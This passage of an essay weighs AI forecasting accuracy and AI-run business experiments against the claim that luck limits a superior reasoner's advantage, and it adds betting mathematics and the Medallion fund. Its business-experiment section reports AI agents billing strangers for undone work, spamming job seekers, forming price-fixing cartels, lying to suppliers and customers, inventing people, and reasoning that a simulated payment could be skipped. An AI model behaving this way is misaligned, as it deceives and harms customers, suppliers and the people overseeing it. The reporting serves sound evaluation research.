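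The bots also seem to have done better on numerical questions than on other kinds. In the spring contest, Metaculus found that the bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice ones and 3.47 on numerical ones. Companies often need numerical forecasts, such as how many coats they will sell, so this result would be encouraging for business use if it held up, but it may not, because there were only 27 numerical questions.

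Metaculus also tested whether more reasoning improves a forecast. It entered eight language models twice with the same prompt, once at a standard setting and once at a setting that made the model reason for longer. The longer-reasoning version did better in all eight pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for example, scored 11.3 points above the average of the Metaculus bots at the higher setting and 4.6 points above it at the standard one. If the setting made no difference and the pairs were independent, the probability of this result would be 1 in 256, but the pairs answered the same questions and so were not fully independent. Switching between search services made no clear difference.

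This is fairly direct evidence that better reasoning improves forecasts even when the information sources stay much the same. But all the bots were less accurate than the best people, so the test cannot show whether more reasoning would still help beyond the human level.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market" questions come from platforms where people bet on events or forecast them. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the best AI system's Brier score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, leaving superforecasters 0.017 ahead. (These scores are adjusted for question difficulty, so they are not comparable with the 0.096 above.) They extended the trend and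 estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

AI models seem to have matched superforecasters a few months earlier. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from the company Cassi AI and combined several language models. A test of whether it was less accurate than superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is almost no evidence of a difference. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, so a small human lead over those systems is more plausible. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

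The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions in fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams forecast better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the matter, but the objection is relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. The comparison also favours people in one way, because ForecastBench uses the median of many superforecasters. As a reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out, a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any particular member.

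A bigger problem is that forecasters can see the market's own estimate and copy it. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 ForecastBench forecasters with market prices and found that 442 did worse than the price and none clearly beat it after an allowance for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it.

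Market questions are therefore poor evidence of independent judgement in people or AI. A company launching a new coat usually has no market price to copy. The Metaculus contest is better evidence because it hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did no better than the market. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s and the AI system's estimate had dipped below 90. The superforecasters were right, but a single decision proves little, and someone who often says 100 per cent will eventually be badly wrong.

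### A ceiling, or a line that is still rising

AI systems should become about as accurate as human forecasters whether or not forecasting has a ceiling near the human level. They should keep improving after that only if there is no such ceiling. AI systems and people appear to be about equally accurate in 2026, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up so far, but parity could not have refuted it.

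In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander calls the prediction "a great test case". He thinks the answer should start to become clear within a year and be decisive within two. In a follow-up, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will become a much better forecaster than people.

There is weak evidence that the bot team's Metaculus scores are levelling off. The team gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, or about two a month, and at that pace it would have gained about eight more by summer. It gained one, with a statistical uncertainty range from a loss of about six points to a gain of about eight. The old pace is therefore only just compatible with the data, but the earlier scores were noisy too, and one season is not enough to establish a plateau.

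Future contests will need many questions to settle the matter. In spring, the head-to-head score varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 18 points. To have a four in five chance of detecting a true lead of d points, a contest needs roughly

n ≈ (2.8 × 18 / d)²

questions. For a lead of five points that is about 100, which one season provides. For a lead of two points it is about 640, or more than six seasons. If AI goes far beyond people, one contest should reveal it, but a small lead could go unnoticed for two years.

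A positive score that grew with each generation of models would be strong evidence against a ceiling at the human level. Scores near zero for several seasons would be evidence for one, particularly if the same models kept improving at other kinds of reasoning. But a plateau could have other causes. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) points out that bots cannot read some web pages that people can, and that they are sometimes overconfident or miss connections. De Neufville has been working with a company that makes forecasting bots, but these are ordinary faults that developers can probably reduce, and they are unrelated to irreducible error.

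Professionals also use AI for research, so their forecasts may improve along with the bots'. The head-to-head score could then stay near zero for years while both became much more accurate. The fixed 2024 human baseline would help detect this, although it doesn't show how good people are now. If AI systems moved well ahead of the 2024 superforecasters but stayed level with today's professionals, both AI systems and people using AI tools would have passed the old human level. That would refute the claim that forecasting had reached a ceiling, but people might still be able to keep up with AI.

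A ceiling on forecasting accuracy could also be tested with AI models alone. Near the ceiling, extra reasoning should stop helping, so the gap between the two versions of each model in the Metaculus experiment should shrink towards zero as the models improve. If the versions that reason for longer keep forecasting better by similar margins, the ceiling is above the models' current level.

Research from before the current language models offers some support for a low ceiling on how well anyone can forecast. Alexander discusses a finding that the prediction markets of 2010 beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports and 6 per cent for films. He objects that these are percentages of the typical error, which can make a real difference look tiny. The arithmetic supports him. If the typical error is 100 for the simple model and 97 for the market, and the market's forecasts were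 the best possible, then the simple model's forecasts were typically √(100² − 97²), or about 24, away from the best possible ones. If the market's forecasts were not the best possible, that distance would be larger.

AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that Alexander trusts the trend too much, and that he would concede too much to Narayanan and Kapoor if forecasting turned out to have a ceiling. The second point seems right, because a ceiling on forecasting would not limit other skills.

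### From short questions to long strategies

Every question in the spring contest had a precise rule for deciding the answer, and all of them had answers by the end of May 2026. A company choosing a strategy wants to know something more like whether people will still buy its petrol cars in ten years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI's accuracy on well-specified questions would extend to vaguer ones with longer horizons.

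A little evidence comes from human forecasts over a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the questions, whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. General forecasting skill thus gave no advantage over knowledge of the subject. An AI system with both might be more accurate than either group. But the result also fits Barak and Edelman's view that skill matters less at long range, and 38 questions are too few to tell whether that view explains it.

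After some philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, 14 years away. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and put the probability at 7 per cent. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. Their agreement is not evidence of accuracy, because all three could share the same mistaken assumptions and nobody can check the forecasts before 2040.

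The same two systems put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI at 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. Alexander, who wants such a treaty, did not accept these forecasts because he thought the question was unlike those the systems had forecast well. A board could dismiss a discouraging forecast for its favourite project for the same reason, and it would be hard to show that the board was wrong.

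Companies also ask what would happen if they took a particular action, such as how many guests a hotel chain would lose by raising its prices by a tenth. If the chain leaves its prices alone, nobody learns the answer, so nobody can score the forecast in a contest. De Neufville argues that a single probability is of limited use to people making decisions, who need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. He thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of work it can do, since in half an hour it can complete research and analysis that would take him a week. A company could use AI to compare forty plans where it once compared three, even if each forecast were no more accurate than a person's.

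In the Kickstarter study, which is closer to business, the best models clearly beat the managers, but the campaigns were short and everyone could see how much each one raised. Csaszar and colleagues also cite Allen and McDonald (2026), in which language models outperformed human decision-makers in simplified strategy simulations. Those simulations had well-defined payoffs, which company strategy often lacks. For example, managers may disagree about whether they want profit this year or a larger market share in five years.

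However, many business decisions depend on questions like those in the contest. A company that supplies parts for electric cars would like to know how many vehicles Tesla will deliver this quarter, and a haulage company next month's fuel price. Metaculus asked about both Tesla's deliveries and the price of petrol. A company can now probably get close to the accuracy of a skilled human team on such questions at a small fraction of the cost, but its rivals can do the same.

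## What happened when AI systems ran businesses

Besides making good forecasts, a business has to find suppliers, set prices, answer customers and get goods delivered. In 2026, several experiments tested whether AI systems could do all of these tasks with real money and real customers, and their businesses lost money. These losses would support the argument from luck only if the businesses failed because of things nobody could have foreseen.

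### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The most recent results, from December 2026, come from *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) by Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that studies what AI systems do when they operate on their own. Three of the strongest models (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon) each invented and ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 businesses lost money.

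In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The models could start more AI agents to help, but they could not contact strangers without being asked. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that customers could not get by asking a chatbot. The delivery rule excluded most goods that take time to make or ship, and the chatbot rule excluded much of what a language model can easily produce.

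The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. Claude's businesses included Same Day Funeral Programs and Rescheck Desk, which prepared the energy-code reports that builders need for permits. Claude's Translated by Tomorrow made one sale, and Gemini's Pine & Crew made none.

| Model | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 and $254 | 0 | $0 |
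| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 and $503 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 and $311 | 1 | $128 |

The true losses were larger, because these figures leave out the cost of running the models.

Astra came first because it did very little. Faisal reports that it spent only $65 per business on advertising and would not agree to websites' terms of service on their behalf. It asked for human help 21 times, although the contest was supposed to run without it. It also read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers it could have served in time. The company said Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. The company also thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

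The pessimism was justified, since none of the other businesses made a profit either. A program that left all its money in the bank would have beaten all three models. But a contest that a program can win by doing nothing is a poor measure of business ability, and an owner has to try selling things to find out what people will buy.

Even as a ranking of losses, the table proves little. Claude's five businesses lost $177, $95, $104, $503 and $134. These losses have a standard deviation of about $171, so the uncertainty in their average (the standard error) is

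171 / √5 ≈ $76

which is large beside an average of $203. To see how easily chance could have put Astra ahead, take the ten results for Astra and Claude and deal them out again at random, five to each. There are 252 ways to do this, and 64 of them, about a quarter, produce a gap at least as big as the real one. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between Astra and Gemini, which only 4 of 252 deals would match. But that gap mostly reflects how much Gemini spent.

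Claude made eleven sales and Gemini made one, but this gap is weaker evidence of a difference in skill than it looks. Ten of the eleven sales came from three businesses, so a few good ideas could account for them, and the same dealing test gives a gap this large about 9 per cent of the time.

The accounts of single businesses are more informative than the averages. Same Day Funeral Programs took $338 from two orders and still lost $503, so it must have spent about $841, or $420 for each $169 order. No plausible amount of luck would have made a business with those costs profitable. Rescheck Desk came much closer to a profit. It took $316 from four orders and lost $134, so two more orders at the same price would have made it profitable if they had cost little to fill. If its advertising could be expected to bring in four orders on average, and the actual number again followed a Poisson distribution,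 it would get six or more about 21 per cent of the time. Rescheck Desk might therefore have made the same decisions and been the only profitable business in the contest.

Luck of this kind does not explain Claude's results as a whole. All the sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. Claude's eleven sales therefore came from roughly 650 clicks, which would have produced 26 sales at the typical rate. If Claude's sites had been as good as typical ones, they would have made eleven sales or fewer in only about one in a thousand contests. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude, since the typical business has probably been open for longer than three days and has some reviews. Even 26 sales at Claude's average price would have brought in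 about $1,640, slightly less than the $1,711 its businesses spent.

Other tests with looser rules had worse results. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300, a computer, 72 hours and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None of them earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and the researchers cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Muse was inactive for over 40 hours in a row. The models used about $2,800 of computing and spent $360 on everything else.

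An earlier test by the same company started with a working product, a simple iPhone app with 61 users. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the model made several legitimate improvements to the code, but the business lacked a way to reach customers, and the model spent most of its 24 hours looking for one. The app finished with 66 users and no new revenue.

### A simulated vending machine

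AI systems do far better in a simulated business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The machine's site costs $2 a day, and the simulation ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

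GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of the model that won MMM-Bench, finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, 31 times what it started with. Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182. The stated margin on Astra's score is $1,074, or about 7 per cent, so this ranking is more informative than one based on three days of losses. Andon Labs found that the best models worked steadily all year and were good at getting low prices from suppliers.

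The simulation removes the kind of uncertainty described in premise 1. Simulated customers buy according to the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week, and these rules stay the same all year. A model that charges too much for crisps in March can observe the effect on sales and lower the price in April. The simulation also has built-in demand for snacks, whereas in MMM-Bench the models had to guess what strangers would want and had three days to test their guesses.

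Unpredictable customers may not explain the whole difference between the simulated and the real businesses. A simulated vending machine also has no staff to manage and no bread to go stale. Models may also behave differently when they can tell that nothing is real. In his talk *Vending-Bench*, the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation anyway. In a version with several competing machines, models formed price-fixing cartels and lied to suppliers about rival offers, and a real company that profited this way could be taken to court.

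Petersson also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic had said that it removed a part of Opus 4.8's training meant to develop business skills, and Petersson links the model's lower score to that change. If he is right, skill at running a shop depends partly on specific practice, and a model can get worse at it even as its general reasoning improves.

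### The vending machine in the office

The first well-known test with a real business was Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claude did not take up one customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. It also lied to people and spent money on cubes of tungsten, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop* mentions that it sold goods at a loss and invented people and meetings. A later AI-run machine went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

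Unpredictable demand did not cause any of these mistakes. The customer who offered $100 had told Claude exactly what they wanted.

### A café and a shop

In April 2026 the company behind MMM-Bench opened a café in Stockholm. People make and serve the coffee, and an AI agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini, manages almost everything else. After about a month the café had sold just over $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000, according to AJC's *The barista is human* (2026). Much of the spending went to one-time setup costs.

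Mona managed the setup well. Landymore reports that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was much worse at daily ordering. Some days it bought too much bread, and other days it ordered too late and the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and, when the staff pointed this out, suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches made with fresh ones, according to the company's own account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame".

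The company says Mona forgot what it had already ordered because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. That is a serious handicap for a manager, but keeping notes would fix much of it.

By early June the café had lost nearly $6,000 before fixed costs, largely because it had spent $15,000 with suppliers and taken $9,000 from customers. Cafés usually spend about a third of their takings on ingredients, which here would be $3,000. Some of the $15,000 probably went on equipment and initial stock. Even so, with the same customers and ordinary purchasing, the café might well have broken even before fixed costs.

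The company then replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, partly because Gemini was easy to fool. When a customer claimed to have a 99 per cent discount, Gemini explained how to get a barista to apply it. GPT-5.5 was harder to fool but may have been too suspicious. Petersson says it turned down an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free, a deal he thought might have been worth accepting. The café's results improved modestly after the change, but the two models faced different conditions, because newspapers were writing about the opening while Gemini was in charge.

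The café was still not making a profit in November. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of them the cost of running the AI matched or exceeded the day's revenue, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. At five dollars a sale, the café would bring in less than $50 a day, so better purchasing could not make it profitable.

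The company's shop in San Francisco has similar problems. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the company signed a three-year lease, gave $100,000 to an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and staff. The shop sells books, candles, prints and games. By 22 June it had taken $17,194 from 512 sales, but running the AI had cost $15,744, which left $1,450 to pay for the goods, staff and rent.

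By September only about $60,000 of the money remained, and revenue was well below the cost of the AI. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, although the shop was in a good location for passing trade, and compared the stock to joke Christmas presents. The reporter had to order a can of Olipop soda from Luna by telephone, and Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. One of the human clerks said it was almost as if he were running the store and the AI had a checklist.

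Luna also had trouble managing people. It wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it while one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, but Stan reports that it recommended dismissal only after the company told it to look up its own rules. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

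### Bad luck and other reasons for failure

Most of the recorded mistakes come from weak judgement or a poor memory. An ordinary café manager would not buy eggs without a stove, and would remember last week's order of gloves. A superior reasoner would presumably avoid such mistakes too, so these mistakes don't show whether it would gain a decisive advantage. They fit other evidence that current models are unreliable at everyday work. For example, in Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), none of the six models met the standard the research group expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work.

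Some of the failures came from limits on what the AI was allowed to do. MMM-Bench did not allow it to contact potential customers directly, which is how many small firms find their first ones. In the shop, people at the company checked the AI's decision to dismiss someone. The models imposed a few limits themselves. Astra would not accept terms of service, and Claude refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, though Gemini entered a made-up one twice. Limits like these could protect human-led firms for a long time if laws require them or customers insist on them. But they would do so even in a perfectly predictable market, so they do not support the argument from luck.

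Short trials are another reason for the losses. Few new businesses make a profit in their first 77 hours, whoever runs them. Three days also allows almost no time for the trial and error that internet companies use to make up for bad guesses. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, a shop that sells to 1.7 per cent of its visitors would need about 925 visitors for each version of a page to detect even a doubling of that rate. Claude's five businesses had about 650 visitors in total. The café and the shop have had months, so lack of time is a weaker explanation in their case.

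The remaining cause, unlucky demand, is the only one that would support the argument from luck. Rescheck Desk may be an example, and perhaps no manager could have made the Stockholm café busy at that address. But these experiments can't show this, because each business existed only once and had no matching human-run business for comparison, which Petersson calls the "N=1 problem". Music Lab could separate luck from quality because it ran the same songs in eight worlds.

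His team is trying to get around this by turning records of real events into simulations it can repeat. In one case, a listener had asked an AI-run radio station for a Nazi-era marching song. Over 25 replays, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Such replays can show how consistently a model decides, but not how real customers would have reacted to a different decision, which one would need to know to measure luck.

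None of these systems is a superior reasoner in business, so even clear proof that they had bad luck would show little about extreme intelligence. The experiments are better evidence against the claim that skill at coding or science quickly leads to skill at making money.

### AI advice for human owners

Randomised trials with human owners avoid some of these problems, because a control group faces the same market. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues worked with 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months. A randomly chosen group could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue or profit.

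The average combined two opposite effects. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by 15 to 20 per cent, depending on the version of the paper, while those who had been doing badly did 8 to 10 per cent worse. The weaker owners seem to have asked for help with harder problems, for which good advice may not exist or may be difficult to tell from bad advice. Comparisons between groups within a sample are less reliable than the overall result, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, the study suggests that how much a person gains from an AI adviser depends on the person's own judgement, which is a difficulty for the human-led firm in Barak and Edelman's thought experiment.

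A newer trial of 515 startups had a more encouraging result. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning showed a randomly chosen group of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. That group found 44 per cent more uses for AI and earned about 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. A few very successful companies can dominate such an average, so the true effect could be much smaller. Like the Indian textile firms, these startups gained from better methods without getting better at predicting taste.

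*Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025), by Lu Fang and colleagues, measured smaller effects much more precisely. They tested AI in seven parts of a large online retail platform's business, each with randomly chosen customers or products. The effect on sales ranged from zero to 16.3 per cent. No one could have predicted what a particular shopper would buy, but across millions of shoppers this randomness largely averaged out. The platform gained most where its existing methods had been poor.

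## How small advantages add up over many decisions

The averaging that made the online retail platform's results so precise can also turn a very small edge into an almost certain profit. Premise 3 of the argument from luck is that a superior reasoner's small remaining edge does not add up to dominance. Simple bets show when a small edge adds up and when it doesn't.

A bettor who stakes $1 at a time on even-money bets and wins 51 per cent of them makes an average of two cents a bet.

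| Number of bets | Average profit | Typical swing (standard deviation) | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2 | $10 | 58% |
| 1,000 | $20 | $32 | 74% |
| 10,000 | $200 | $100 | 98% |

The last column counts half of the ties as being ahead. (After 100 bets, the bettor is strictly ahead 54 per cent of the time and exactly level 8 per cent.) The average profit grows in proportion to the number of bets n, but the typical swing grows only with its square root, because wins and losses partly cancel. If p is the chance of winning a bet, the average profit divided by the typical swing is about

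(2p − 1) × √n

This works only if the bets are independent. Someone who places 10,000 separate one-dollar bets on the same football match wins or loses all of them together, and is ahead 51 per cent of the time. A much weaker connection does nearly as much harm. If every pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, then n bets are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 10,000 bets are worth about 99, and the chance of being ahead drops from 98 per cent to about 58. Even a billion such bets would be worth no more than 100.

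Real investments often move together. *How many independent bets are there in an emerging market?* (Polakow and Gebbie, 2018) examined about four years of daily returns on 41 of the most traded shares in Johannesburg. Gold miners tended to move together, and so did banks. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the 41 shares amounted to no more than eight independent bets. Adding government bonds raised the total to nine, and adding 13 foreign assets raised it to 13. The rule ignores any source of movement smaller than one average share, so a trader who can exploit very small movements may have more independent bets than this. Even so, a manager who treated the 41 shares as 41 independent bets would be badly overconfident.

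### Reinvesting the winnings

A bettor who always stakes $1 can expect the same profit from every hundred bets. Someone who reinvests the winnings can make larger and larger bets, and Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how fast the money can grow. Kelly imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before anyone else does, although the wire is sometimes wrong. Betting everything each time gives the highest average wealth, but one wrong message leaves the gambler with nothing. Kelly therefore looked for the fraction f of the gambler's money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. Each win multiplies the money by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f, so the growth per bet, measured in doublings, is

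G = p log₂(1 + f) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − f)

This is largest when f = 2p − 1, and it then equals

G = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the entropy of the outcome, which measures the gambler's remaining uncertainty about each result after hearing the wire. A gambler with no useful information is betting on a coin toss, which has an entropy of one bit, so the money doesn't grow. With a perfect wire the entropy is zero, and the money doubles with every bet.

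| Bets won | Best stake, as a share of the gambler's money | Bets needed to double the money |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | about 3,470 |
| 55% | 10% | 138 |
| 60% | 20% | 34 |

A gambler who wins 60 per cent of the time has ten times the edge of one who wins 51 per cent, but doubles their money about 100 times as fast, because the growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the edge. A superior reasoner with a much bigger edge than its rivals would therefore gain far more than a comparison of win rates suggests.

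The doubling times are typical but not guaranteed. After 3,470 bets at 51 per cent, a gambler who follows Kelly's rule still has about a 28 per cent chance of having less money than at the start. After 10,000 bets the chance of being ahead is about 84 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for someone who always stakes $1. The chance is lower under Kelly's rule because the stakes grow, which makes a late run of losses more expensive.

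Staking too much can cancel the edge. A gambler who wins 51 per cent of bets and stakes 4 per cent of the money each time, twice the best amount, gets no long-run growth. One who stakes 10 per cent will typically have about 5 per cent of the original money left after 1,000 bets. The average across many such gamblers would rise about sevenfold, but a few very lucky ones would hold nearly all the money. Overconfidence also leads to staking too much, since a gambler who wins 51 per cent of bets but believes the figure is 52 will stake 4 per cent. A trader who forecasts better than the market therefore also needs to know how much better.

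Kelly thought the theory might apply to other economic activities, provided people could reinvest their profits and vary their stakes. As a counterexample, the paper describes a gambler who may bet only one dollar a week and may not reinvest. Because the winnings never compound, this gambler should take whichever bet has the best expected return.

### Skill and breadth

Investment managers use a related rule, which Richard Grinold published in 1989 and which *Quant 4.0* (2023) calls the fundamental law of active management:

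IR = IC × √breadth

The information ratio (IR) is the amount by which a manager beats a benchmark, divided by how much that amount varies. The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation between the manager's predictions and the actual returns. The rule counts breadth over a year. For even-money bets, IC is 2p − 1, so Grinold's rule gives the same ratio of profit to swing as before.

Being able to make many decisions can be worth more than being very good at each one. A trader who makes 10,000 independent decisions a year has an information ratio of 2 even if the correlation between predictions and results is only 0.02. A manager who makes 20 decisions a year would need a correlation of 0.45 to match that, which in even-money bets means being right 72 per cent of the time.

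But skill and breadth are hard to increase together. *Quant 4.0* points out that a trader can make more bets by acting on weaker signals, but more of those signals will be false. Polakow and Gebbie make a similar objection about new markets, arguing that someone who understands the earnings of South African industrial companies may know nothing useful about private companies in China.

Skill also changes over time, according to *Turnover-Adjusted Information Ratio* (2021). The paper describes a revised rule that divides the average information coefficient (IC), the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, by its variability. Suppose a trader's true IC averages 0.02 but varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.02. The information ratio then can't exceed 1, even with a million decisions a year, because a bad year makes the method less accurate across all of them.

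### The Medallion fund

Medallion, a fund run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, is probably the best real example of a small edge applied many times. *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches ... Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) reports that the fund's returns averaged 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year. The figures come from a book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, and the firm declined to comment on them. Medallion holds thousands of positions at a time, some for moments and others for a week or two. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of the firm, allegedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75 per cent of its millions of trades.

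Luck does not plausibly explain such a record. Even if ordinary funds avoided a loss in seven years out of ten, only about one in 63,000 would go 31 years without one, and hardly any of those would average close to 66 per cent.

The alleged win rate is second-hand, and it cannot fully explain Medallion's record by itself. If the fund made a million independent even-money bets a year and won 50.75 per cent of them, its average yearly profit would be 15 times the typical swing around that average. *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?* (Guo and Liu, 2024) lists yearly returns whose average is only about twice the swing. At that win rate, about 19,000 independent bets a year would produce such a record. Medallion's trades probably depend on one another a good deal, and its edge probably varies between years. Some of the variation came from unusually high returns, as in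 2008, its best year, when many other investors lost heavily.

| Year | Size of the fund | Trading profit before fees | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $20 million | $3 million | 15% |
| 1998 | $1.1 billion | $628 million | 57% |
| 2002 | $5.2 billion | $2.7 billion | 51% |
| 2008 | $5.2 billion | $7.9 billion | 152% |
| 2010 | $10 billion | $5.8 billion | 58% |
| 2018 | $10 billion | $7.6 billion | 76% |

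Renaissance pays out Medallion's profits to keep the fund at about the same size, and the fund has taken no outside money since 1993. If Medallion had kept all its profits from 2010 onward and somehow earned the same yearly returns, its $10 billion would have grown to about $1.3 trillion by the end of 2018. It actually made about $64 billion over those nine years.

Guo and Liu use this to correct the common mistake of simply compounding the yearly returns, which gives 63 per cent a year and would have turned the original $20 million into $78 trillion. Allowing for the profits that left the fund, they estimate a compounded return of 31.8 per cent, with 51.8 per cent in the first 14 years and only 19.1 per cent in the last 17. These estimates leave out any earnings on the money investors took out, so they understate how rich an investor could have become. But they fairly describe how the fund's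 own growth slowed from exponential to roughly linear.

Campbell Harvey, a finance professor whom Whyte interviewed, thinks returns would have fallen if Renaissance had put more money into the same strategies. The results of the firm's other funds, which accept outside investors and use different strategies, support this. Two of them gained 8.5 and 3.2 per cent in 2018, when Medallion gained 76 per cent. If the firm's staff were talented enough to earn 76 per cent on any amount of money, the firm would have had little reason to offer its clients anything else.

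Medallion had other advantages besides good predictions. Harvey suspects that it trades unusually cheaply and notes that its staff rarely leave, which keeps its methods secret. Zuckerman emphasizes its ability to borrow heavily at low cost, which multiplies the return on investors' own money. Breadth also helped Medallion make bigger bets, because it made profits steadier, and steady profits make lenders more willing to lend.

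### AI traders in 2026

If AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, some of them should be able to make money by forecasting. Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, are an obvious place to try. Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that, at a conference in June 2026, the founder of one AI forecasting company said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder said his company was beating the stock market by 25 per cent. Alexander believed them both.

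*Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) also makes the Kalshi claim. It puts the figure at roughly $1.9 million and says that Theo Summer made the money before co-founding the company, Preseen. Agarwal led the first investment in Preseen, so this is not independent confirmation.

Turning $35 into $1.9 million takes almost 16 doublings. Someone who sized their bets by Kelly's formula and won 60 per cent of them at even money would typically need about 540 bets, or two or three a day for seven months. At a 55 per cent win rate, they would need about 2,200. The claim could therefore be true if the forecaster was much better than the market, the bets were fairly independent, and the forecaster was willing to risk a large share of the money each time.

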